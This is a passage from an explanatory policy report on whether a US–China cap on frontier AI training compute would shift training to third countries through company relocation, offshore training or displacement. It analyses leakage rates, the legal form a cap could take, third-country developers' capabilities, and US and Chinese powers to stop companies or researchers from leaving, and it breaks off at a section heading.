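# Would a US–China limit on frontier AI training push the training to other countries?

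## What a limit on the United States and China would cover, and three ways training could move

Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. It takes very large numbers of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Most of the developers that do it are American or Chinese, so some proposals to restrain AI development begin with those two countries. A two-country cap is an agreed ceiling on training that would bind only the United States and China. No such cap existed in early December 2026.

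Part of the appeal of a shared limit is that neither side has to hold back alone. When Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). A limit on both countries would address that fear, but the same fear would remain about everyone else. Developers might move their training to a third country, meaning any country other than the United States and China, or developers already there might catch up and exceed the limit.

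### What the cap would count

Most proposed ceilings limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and adding one to the exponent means ten times as much computation.

There are two common ways to estimate the figure. The first method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six, since each parameter takes part in about six operations for each token. By this method, a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. The second multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the running time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip,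 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

Compute is practical to regulate because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. Inspectors can also count chips and power supplies. Several laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law of 2025 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold brings duties such as testing and disclosure, whereas a cap would use a similar threshold to prohibit training. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, also sets its limits in FLOP.

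Training computation has known faults as a measure. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, so a fixed ceiling would allow stronger models each year unless the parties lowered it. The parties would also have to decide which computation counts toward the total, because much of a model's ability now comes from further training after the main run, and a developer might use one model to write training data for the next or divide one large run into several smaller ones.

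The level of the cap also affects how many places could host a forbidden run. A site needs roughly 100,000 H100s to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP within a month, but only about 1,000 to exceed 10²⁴, which is within reach of a fairly ordinary data centre. A stricter cap would therefore forbid more training in the United States and China, but more countries could host a run that exceeds it. Such a run could still fall short of the frontier, because runs had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025 and the resulting models would still exist.

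### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments talk about AI, but their public agreements have not covered the amount of training. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, judged that their first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, failed to make meaningful progress. The American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks. The Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China, he and President Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI between the governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

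During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments established that dialogue as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. The White House reported that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed alongside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is small, but a cap would need both governments to sign the same definition of what it limits.

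The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The new element was an agreement, described by Bessent afterwards, that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to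 steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump also told NBC that both leaders favoured some minimum guardrails, which they had not defined, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its report deserves some caution. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account describes a session of the dialogue itself, so it is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

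American officials' public statements suggest that they do not favour a ceiling. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times noted. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

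Some supporters of the talks do not want them to produce a cap either. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* for a modest exchange of technical practice and against anything resembling arms control, which would include a cap on training. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

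### Three ways training could move

If the two governments did agree on a cap, "training would move abroad" could describe quite different events.

Company relocation means that a developer moves its headquarters, staff, money and models to a third country. For example, a San Francisco developer could re-register in London, transfer its models to the new company and bring over the researchers who know how to train the forbidden model.

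In offshore training, a developer stays in its home country and trains in a data centre that it owns or rents in a third country. For example, a Beijing company might rent chips in Malaysia for its next large run. Its engineers could work by remote access, which means using the chips over a network without owning or receiving them. The Commerce Department's November restrictions concern this kind of arrangement, but they are meant to deny China computing power and do not limit anyone's total training.

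In displacement, no company relocates. Instead, developers already in third countries do the training that the cap forbids in the United States and China. Suppose the cap holds back the American rivals of Mistral, a French developer. Customers who want a stronger model turn to Mistral, investors follow them, and Mistral pays for a training run it could not afford before. The cap has caused that run even though no American or Chinese company evaded it.

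The way training moves affects how easily the United States or China could prevent it. Either government can restrain a company that is trying to leave and forbid its own companies to rent chips abroad, but it has no such authority over a French company in France.

### Measuring the leak

Climate economists use the leakage rate to measure this problem when one country restricts emissions and factories elsewhere produce more. The rate is the increase in the restricted activity outside the capped countries divided by the reduction inside them.

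Suppose that without a cap, data centres in the United States and China would do 100 units of above-ceiling training in a year, and data centres everywhere else would do 5. With the cap, the two countries do 10 units and the rest of the world does 32. Training falls by 90 units in the two countries and rises by 27 elsewhere, so the leakage rate is 27 divided by 90, or 30%. The world total falls from 105 units to 42. At a leakage rate of 100%, the cap would move training to other countries without reducing the total, and above 100% the total would rise.

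The rate depends heavily on what third countries would have done without the cap. If they would have done 20 units anyway, because they were already building data centres, then only 12 of the 32 units are extra and the rate drops to about 13%. Simply comparing the year before the cap with the year after it would wrongly count the growth that was already coming as an effect of the cap.

Even a low leakage rate might not mean the cap had succeeded. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a climate policy with 5% leakage keeps 95% of its benefit. AI training may be different. A 5% rate would be a good result for a cap meant to slow the general pace of development, but a cap meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing at all would fail if the one training run in twenty that went abroad produced that model.

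### Territory, persons or goods

Much of the disagreement over whether training would move to other countries depends on what the limit would cover. It could apply to training in the United States or China, training by American or Chinese companies and citizens wherever they are, or training on chips made with the two countries' technology.

Suppose the ceiling on a training run is 10²⁶ FLOP. Alder, an invented American developer with its offices in California, wants to rent a data centre near Abu Dhabi for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The data centre belongs to an Emirati company and runs on Nvidia chips.

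A cap on training within each country's territory would permit the run, since the chips are in the United Arab Emirates. Alder's engineers would still direct the run from California, so the cap could cover it if "training" were defined to include directing a run from the United States. Without such a clause, Alder could avoid the cap by sending its largest training runs abroad. It could then bring the finished model home and sell it there, unless a separate rule prevented that.

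A cap on persons would forbid the run because Alder is American, wherever the chips are. Alder might then set up an Emirati subsidiary, so the cap would also have to cover companies that Americans own or control. If Alder moved to Abu Dhabi and its owners sold their shares, it might escape the cap, but American citizens on its staff would still break the law by working on the run. The cap would not apply to a French developer, which could rent the same data centre and train as much as it liked.

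A cap on goods would apply to the chips wherever they went. Nvidia designs them in California, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. The United States already claims authority over such chips through its foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A licence could let the Emirati owner buy the chips on condition that nobody uses them for a training run above the ceiling. The condition would bind the owner whether the customer was Alder or the French developer. It would have less effect on chips the owner had already bought on easier terms. China would need a matching rule for its own chips, or the owner could fill the data centre with those instead.

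| Who trains above the ceiling in Abu Dhabi | Cap on territory | Cap on persons | Cap on goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, still based in California (offshore training) | Permits it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Alder, after moving to Abu Dhabi (company relocation) | Permits it | Binds American staff, perhaps not the company | Forbids it |
| A French developer (displacement) | Permits it | Permits it, unless Americans or Chinese take part | Forbids it |

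The entries in the goods column hold only if the rule covers the chips in question and somebody can detect a violation, and both are large assumptions. A cap on goods would also reach beyond the two countries that agreed to it. A company in the Emirates, for example, would need Washington's permission to use its own machines as it wished, even though the Emirates had not signed the agreement. A real agreement would probably mix the three forms, and people who argue about leakage often have different mixtures in mind.

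One view is that the limit would push training to other countries, because they have, or could soon get, the chips, electricity and desire to host it. Another is that American and Chinese companies could not leave, because their staff, money, chips and legal obligations tie them to their home countries. A third is that the limit would last only if the United States and China extended it to other countries.

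## The case that training would move abroad

A US–China limit would not bind other countries, so training could move abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective, because the less cautious would carry on after others stopped. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want a halt, so they have no reason to exaggerate this problem.

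Their team, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, described several ways AI development could move outside a partial agreement. A signatory country might secretly move its research somewhere unmonitored. Researchers might emigrate, and the team believes so few people can do this work, only thousands or tens of thousands, that a few emigrants could transform a small programme. Companies outside the agreement might also undercut those inside, which would have to pay to comply.

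### When it pays to leave

A developer has a reason to train abroad when the forbidden model is worth more to it than the trouble of leaving:

V(uncapped) − V(capped) > M + p × F

V(uncapped) is what the developer expects to earn from the model it would train without a limit, and V(capped) is what it expects to earn from the best model the cap permits. M is the cost of moving. The last term is the expected penalty, where p is the chance that a government catches and punishes the developer and F is what the punishment would cost.

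Suppose Alder, the invented Californian developer, expects to make $50 billion from an uncapped model and $20 billion from a capped one, so moving abroad would gain it $30 billion. The move itself would cost $8 billion. Alder also estimates a 25% chance of being punished, which would cost it $60 billion, so the expected penalty is $15 billion. The total expected cost is $23 billion, less than the gain, so Alder moves. If the chance of punishment were 40%, the total would be $32 billion and Alder would stay.

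The value of the uncapped model depends mostly on who can buy it. The MIRI team proposes that countries in the agreement ban imports of AI services from countries outside it. If the ban closed the American and Chinese markets to Alder, its $50 billion might shrink to less than it could earn by staying at home. The ban would matter less if the main customer were a host government that wanted the model for its armed forces. A longer cap would also make an uncapped model more valuable, because rivals would stay behind for longer.

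The value of a model trained under the limit depends on how high the limit is and how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, models trained under a fixed limit might improve enough to keep a developer from moving abroad. MIRI's draft would prevent this improvement by also restricting research into better methods. That would make the halt firmer, but a company that complied would be left with an ageing product and have more reason to leave.

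A company that moved would have to pay for chips and buildings, lose months of work, and persuade its staff to go. Offshore training avoids much of this. The US and Chinese governments both have considerable powers to block a departure, and people who think companies could not leave rely mainly on those powers.

Displacement needs a different test because a company like Mistral is already abroad. Mistral could train in France without paying to move or breaking any law, but it would have to pay to catch up with the capped companies. Displacement therefore depends on whether revenue from customers who leave those companies because of the cap would cover that expense.

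### Why the cap itself raises the prize

Under most regulations, a company's only reason to leave is to avoid the cost of complying. A steelmaker that moves to escape a carbon price saves money, but its rivals at home can still make equally good steel. A developer that moved abroad to escape a cap on AI training could also offer a better product than its rivals at home, because the cap would limit the quality of their models.

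If five equally good developers share a $100 billion market, each earns $20 billion. If a training cap then applies to all five, but one evades it and wins 60% of the market with a stronger model, that developer earns $60 billion, three times what it earned before the cap. The reward for evading the cap grows as the cap gets stricter and the other four comply more fully.

The reward for leaving shrinks as more developers leave. If a second developer leaves, the two might earn $35 billion each, and a third would earn even less. The inequality could therefore hold for the first company to leave but not for the next. That would keep the leakage rate low, though perhaps not low enough for a cap meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

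Competition among host countries could lower the cost of moving. A host would gain investment, skilled jobs and perhaps early use of the world's strongest model, while everyone would share the danger from it. The MIRI team makes this point about companies, which would keep the profits from a risky model but could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Governments in the same position might compete by offering cheap electricity, land and a promise of light rules. A host that insisted on safety tests would risk losing the project to a country that did not. A host could also reduce the chance of punishment by refusing to share information with Washington or Beijing.

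Whether any country has enough chips and power to make such an offer is a separate matter. The incentive to make one seems real.

### How far behind the next developers are

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expected the next closest developer to undermine a US–China agreement that lacked global enforcement, "likely in a couple of years". They said it was unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

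Their only source for these figures is *AI Trends*, a set of charts by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The charts compare the best models from each country over time. The company's Intelligence Index combines a model's results on several tests into one score. Such charts can show how far a country has lagged so far, but they cannot show how many chips it could obtain or how its developers would behave under a cap. "A couple of years" is thus a judgement based on past gaps. Other evidence supports the six-month figure for China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

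The position of third countries has changed since that estimate. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked South Korea third in the world, and the South Korean newspaper Edaily reported that two of the country's companies, Motif Technologies and Upstage, had the highest-scoring models from outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis often changes its index, and scores from different versions are not comparable, so each model has to be compared with the leading model on roughly the same version.

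| Model | Developer | Score | Best score in the world at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, South Korea | 47 | 61 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, South Korea | 42 | 61 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 35 | 61 |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models, United Arab Emirates | 31 | 53 |

The South Korean scores come from Money Today (2026), and the 61 is the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. K2 Horizon, which a university institute in Abu Dhabi released in September, scored 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. That month, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53 each.

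Europe is further behind than its prominence in these debates might suggest. Mistral Large 4, released in October, scores 26 in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, but that score comes from a newer version of the index and can't be compared with those in the table. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, rated Mistral "mid-tier at best" in 2026 and noted that European computing still depends on American cloud companies. The other developers in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) include Cohere in Canada and Preferred Networks and Sakana AI in Japan. Sakana claims that its Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos, but the system uses American laboratories' work as interchangeable parts.

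*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, converts a gap in points into months by finding the earliest proprietary model with the same score and counting the time between the two releases. Motif 3 came out in July 2026. In the June results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from early 2026, had 46 points, one fewer than Motif 3. That comparison puts Motif 3 about half a year behind, or more if an older proprietary model scored as high.

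Half a year is far less than a couple of years, but the score probably overstates Motif's ability. Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters but needs relatively little computation because it uses only about 13 billion of them on each token. If Motif trained it on 17 trillion tokens, the main run took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would be just over the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft, but only about 1% of a ceiling of 10²⁶. Motif would have to train a model many times larger before it was doing something that a 10²⁶ ceiling would forbid an American rival to do.

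The computation required gives a rough check on "a couple of years". If methods keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Motif would then need about eight times the computation it used for Motif 3, or about 11,000 H100s for a month. That is expensive but conceivable for a company with state backing. Motif may lack that backing, since Asia Business Daily's *Government* reported that the company did not advance to the next round of South Korea's national AI programme despite its score. If the frontier stood at 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap began, Motif would need ten times as much computation.

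### Whether followers could take the lead

These estimates assume that developers in third countries would keep improving after the leaders stopped, but they might not. Followers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude. *America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that if followers depend on American models in this way, an American slowdown alone might slow everybody. The essay presents this as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

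Distillation cannot explain all of the Chinese laboratories' progress. Axios quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, was too good to be explained by distillation. *America First* also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. However, a two-country cap would move training only to developers outside the US and China, and they have less of a record of such work.

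Matching the frontier would also be easier than passing it. Moonshot has released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and in July Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it within three points of Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. A cap could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A developer in Seoul or Abu Dhabi could therefore start a few months behind the frontier, however its own models score, so "a couple of years" looks too long an estimate for matching it. To go further, the developer would need new ideas and a great deal of computing power, and the gap in those is much wider. In Epoch AI's data, as charted by Poleg, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind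 frontier models.

### The same argument against any limit

Critics of AI treaties argue that the United States should accept no limit on training because the training would move abroad. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) warned that if the United States accepted a limit, other nations would use the opening "to either catch up or potentially even race ahead". Keegan McBride is a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank. They argued that states cheat on agreements when their security or prosperity is at stake. They also thought AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because training was quickly becoming affordable to more countries and inspectors would need access to secret models and code, which no government or company would grant.

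The rivals they had in mind were mainly China and Russia. They quoted the columnist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that neither had plans to stop. A two-country cap would bind China, so their main example would apply only if China cheated. Russia would remain outside the cap, but Axios's survey of leading models abroad includes no Russian developer. Their argument applies to this cap only if a third country could overtake both powers, and they did not name one.

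In 2026, readers commenting on an Astral Codex Ten blog post that defended a mutual pause worried that China would cheat, or would use the time to catch up in chip manufacturing. One of them doubted that any American administration would keep its word either.

The MIRI team describes the danger from third countries in more detail than these critics do. McBride and Thierer conclude from the risk of being overtaken that the United States should not sign, while the MIRI team concludes that the signatories should extend the limit to all other countries. They disagree about whether an extended limit could be enforced, and the risk that training would move abroad does not settle that question.

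### How fear of leakage could prevent a cap

The prospect of training moving abroad could keep countries from adopting a cap at all. The MIRI team reports the objection that countries will never adopt the agreement because they will not give up a lead only to see less cautious countries overtake them.

A government deciding whether to sign might weigh the benefit B if the cap holds against the loss L if a third country overtakes it. If q is the probability of being overtaken, signing makes sense when (1 − q) × B is greater than q × L. A government that thinks the loss would be four times as large as the benefit should therefore sign only if it thinks q is below 20%. A cap with a 75% chance of holding would fail this test.

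Each government would also estimate q and L for itself. South Korea, Japan, France and Canada are American allies, and the Emirates are a close partner. If training moved to those countries, the United States could hope to share in the results. China could not, so it might see a leaky cap as a limit on China that exempts America's friends. China may therefore have more to fear from leakage than the United States does, although American critics have written more about it.

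The United States and China might still fear training elsewhere after signing an agreement. The MIRI team warns that if a country outside the agreement seemed close to superintelligence, signatories might abandon the agreement and join the race if they still had their own chips and doubted that anyone could stop that country. Monitoring outsiders would also cost money, especially in the early years, when there would be many countries to watch and few to share the work. Smaller countries might stay out to avoid that cost, which would leave more places where training could move.

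### What would have to be true

The case depends on several assumptions that evidence could overturn:

- At least one third country can obtain enough chips and electricity for training above the ceiling, and can keep its supply after the United States and China object. All three ways of moving depend on this.
- Its government would accept the anger of both powers in return for the investment.
- For company relocation, enough of the key researchers, investors and models could leave despite the home government. For offshore training, a company could rent distant chips without detection or without serious punishment.
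- An uncapped model could earn enough from customers outside any import ban.
- For displacement, developers in third countries could go beyond the existing frontier with no stronger model to learn from.

A low ceiling makes the first assumption easier to satisfy, and Motif has probably exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP already. Exceeding a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would require a far larger site and a developer prepared to use it.

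## The case that American and Chinese companies could not leave

A company's own government could try to stop it from moving abroad to escape the cap. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay on the blog of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argued that the US executive branch could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would.

Redwood considered a company that wants to escape US government control, perhaps to avoid strict rules against catastrophic risk. A cap would be such a rule. Re-registering in London while still renting computers from Amazon or Microsoft would not be enough, because the US government could still put pressure on the company through them. To be independent, the company would have to take its chips, staff, money and model weights (the model's parameters) with it.

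### How Washington could stop a departure

The Commerce Department controls exports of AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations. Taking a controlled chip out of the United States is an export even if the company doesn't sell it, so the government can require a licence and then refuse to grant it. Smuggling would not get around these controls. Redwood estimated that smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier company would have to move millions.

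The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president may freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Alder would need a foreign landlord and a foreign bank to move to Abu Dhabi, so the Act could stop the company even if it left every chip behind. The president can use either power without a new vote in Congress, and people who defy the orders can go to prison.

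The same orders would make it illegal for American banks, cloud providers, shipping companies and advisers to help Alder, so it would have to move alone. It could hardly keep the move secret with hundreds or thousands of employees.

Alder might abandon its American assets and start again. Redwood thought a company that did this would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. The company would lose its American investors, and international banks that want to do business in the United States would refuse to serve it. Washington could also press chip manufacturers not to supply it. Redwood believed that most of the computing power frontier companies use is in the United States, but acknowledged in a footnote that it had not found good estimates for every company.

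If Redwood is right, the 25% chance of punishment assumed for Alder was far too low. At a 90% chance, the total expected cost of leaving would be $62 billion, more than twice what Alder hoped to gain. Companies would also lose the threat of leaving as a bargaining tool, since it would not frighten a government that could stop them.

### How far the emergency powers reach

Two parts of IEEPA might limit this plan. One is its list of presidential powers. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Learning Resources v. Trump that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which the Trump administration had justified by the president's power to "regulate" imports. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explained that the Court went through the list, which includes preventing or prohibiting exports, and found no mention of tariffs or duties.

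Blocking Alder's move would use powers on the list, so the ruling leaves Redwood's argument mostly intact. Redwood made the same distinction between taxes and outright restrictions. But the Court held the president closely to the words of the Act, which concern property in which a foreigner has some interest. Those words cover Alder's payment to an Emirati landlord more clearly than they cover its Californian bank account.

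The other limit is the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using IEEPA to control "informational materials". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says the amendment arguably covers Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs. An Anthropic customer made that argument in a lawsuit in June 2026. If a court agreed, the president could still use IEEPA to block Alder's money, but perhaps not its weights. The exemption would more plausibly cover a finished model than one Alder had yet to train, because the sanctions rules protect material that already exists.

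The government could avoid this problem by using export-control law, which has no Berman Amendment. That law, however, exempts software that has already spread widely. Alder could try to qualify by publishing its weights, but then all its competitors would have them too.

### Whether export controls still cover model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). This was the only control written specifically for weights, and the government never enforced the rule. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

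Commerce can still control a model by sending its developer an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent one to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable or Mythos, another of the company's models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

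Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questioned the order's legal basis. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and its published opinions held that using software over a network was not an export. These doubts matter less for a company that is leaving, because Alder would have to transfer its weights to Abu Dhabi, whereas a customer who sends Fable a question never receives Fable's weights. The Harvard essay argued that access to weights is probably a "release" of technology, which export law can restrict.

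The order also showed how quickly the executive branch can act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the letter had not needed review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026).

Even so, the letter has to arrive before the company sends the weights abroad. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer in about 27 minutes. Redwood wrote that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal, but because there is no standing control on weights, it may not be illegal until the government acts.

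Officials would have more time to stop chips from leaving. The export rules do not currently require a licence for every destination, and an American company could ship advanced chips to Britain without one. But packing, shipping and reinstalling 100,000 chips would take months, and the Commerce Department could write its letter in a day. The law therefore gives Washington strong control over a company's machines and money, but weaker control over its files.

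### Manus and China's hold on its companies

China's commerce ministry lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app. The government can also stop individuals from leaving the country. Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as research and coding by itself, is the best-known test of what Beijing will do when an AI company goes abroad.

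Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta completed its purchase of the company in late December. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put the price at about $2 billion and reported that China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January.

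On 27 April China's planning agency ordered the parties to Meta's acquisition of Manus to withdraw, although Meta had already owned the company for four months. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and referred only to "laws and regulations". The order prohibited foreign investment in Manus, so Beijing treated the ownership of a company headquartered in Singapore as something it could control. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block* reported that Meta and Manus had several weeks to restore the Chinese assets to their original state.

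They complied, and by June Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Tencent and other earlier shareholders then bought the company back for $2 billion. Manus became independent again on 1 September with its founders in charge, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

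Even after Manus moved its headquarters, Beijing still had power over some of its people as well as some of its assets. In August, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, cited the Financial Times in reporting that China planned to lift a travel ban on the founders. The chief executive, Xiao Hong, had told employees that he would soon return to Singapore.

The case is weaker evidence about relocation than about foreign takeovers. Manus had been a Singapore company for about half a year when Beijing announced its review, which followed the sale to Meta. Regulators told Manus that its operations would be unaffected once it separated from Meta. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026) reported that the authorities objected to the move itself, because Manus had made it without their approval. But the remedy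 was a change of owner, and Xiao's plans suggest that Manus kept its base in Singapore.

Manus also took much less out of China than a frontier developer would. It built its agent on existing Western language models, so no Chinese frontier model left with it. Beijing would have stronger reasons to stop Moonshot, which trains its own models.

### What researchers could take with them

Governments have more trouble stopping people from taking knowledge abroad in their heads. The MIRI team feared that a few emigrants could transform a small programme abroad. Redwood replied that the expertise individuals have memorised is probably not enough to compete with American companies.

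A researcher remembers which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and can save a new employer from repeating those failures. But nobody can memorise a trillion parameters, the training data or the code that keeps 100,000 chips working together. The new employer would have to rebuild all of that and obtain the chips to use it.

Redwood's reply is convincing if the companies back home keep improving, but a cap would stop them from training beyond a set limit. Suppose a group of Alder's researchers joins a company in Seoul and needs three years to rebuild what they left behind. Without a cap, Alder would have made three more years of progress by then. Under a fixed cap, Alder might have improved only through better methods, and the company in Seoul could overtake it by using more computing power.

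This weakens Redwood's conclusion as it applies to a cap, although its points about money and chips still hold. It also means that company relocation can become displacement, because if a company cannot leave but its best people can, they may strengthen a rival already abroad. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, and the American government did not stop them. In reply to readers, Redwood's author accepted that American staff could probably move abroad, but expected a mass exodus to provoke a stronger political response than a few people leaving for Mistral.

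China has been stricter about people. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. This advice was much milder than the ban on Manus's founders, and it concerned travel to a country that the cap would also bind. But a government willing to restrict researchers' travel to the United States could also stop them from taking jobs in countries outside the cap, such as Singapore.

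The United States has no similar practice of keeping its citizens at home. Its strongest power over staff applies to foreigners, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction two weeks after its June letter. Without the exemption, they could not have worked on the model, and some would have had a new reason to look for a job abroad.

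### The chips that Washington already lets go

Readers of Redwood's essay pointed out that the US government was not tightly controlling AI hardware. It was letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and companies were building data centres in the Middle East. Mayer Brown (2026) described a January rule that allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, to Chinese customers under certain conditions. The readers asked why commercial pressure, if it could open the Chinese market, would not also let an American developer leave.

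Redwood's author took this as weak evidence that the administration might be more permissive than expected, but saw important differences between exporting chips and letting a developer leave. Nvidia's sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States, whereas a developer that leaves takes some of its profits elsewhere. Officials can defend chip exports as a way to make other countries depend on American companies, but they can't defend losing a headquarters that way. They can also stop the exports later, but would struggle to force a company to come back.

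These are good reasons to expect Washington to treat Alder's departure more severely than an Nvidia sale, but they are much weaker evidence that Washington would stop offshore training. If Alder stays in California and trains in Abu Dhabi, its profits and headquarters remain American, and the government can order the company to stop at any time.

### If a government wanted the training to go abroad

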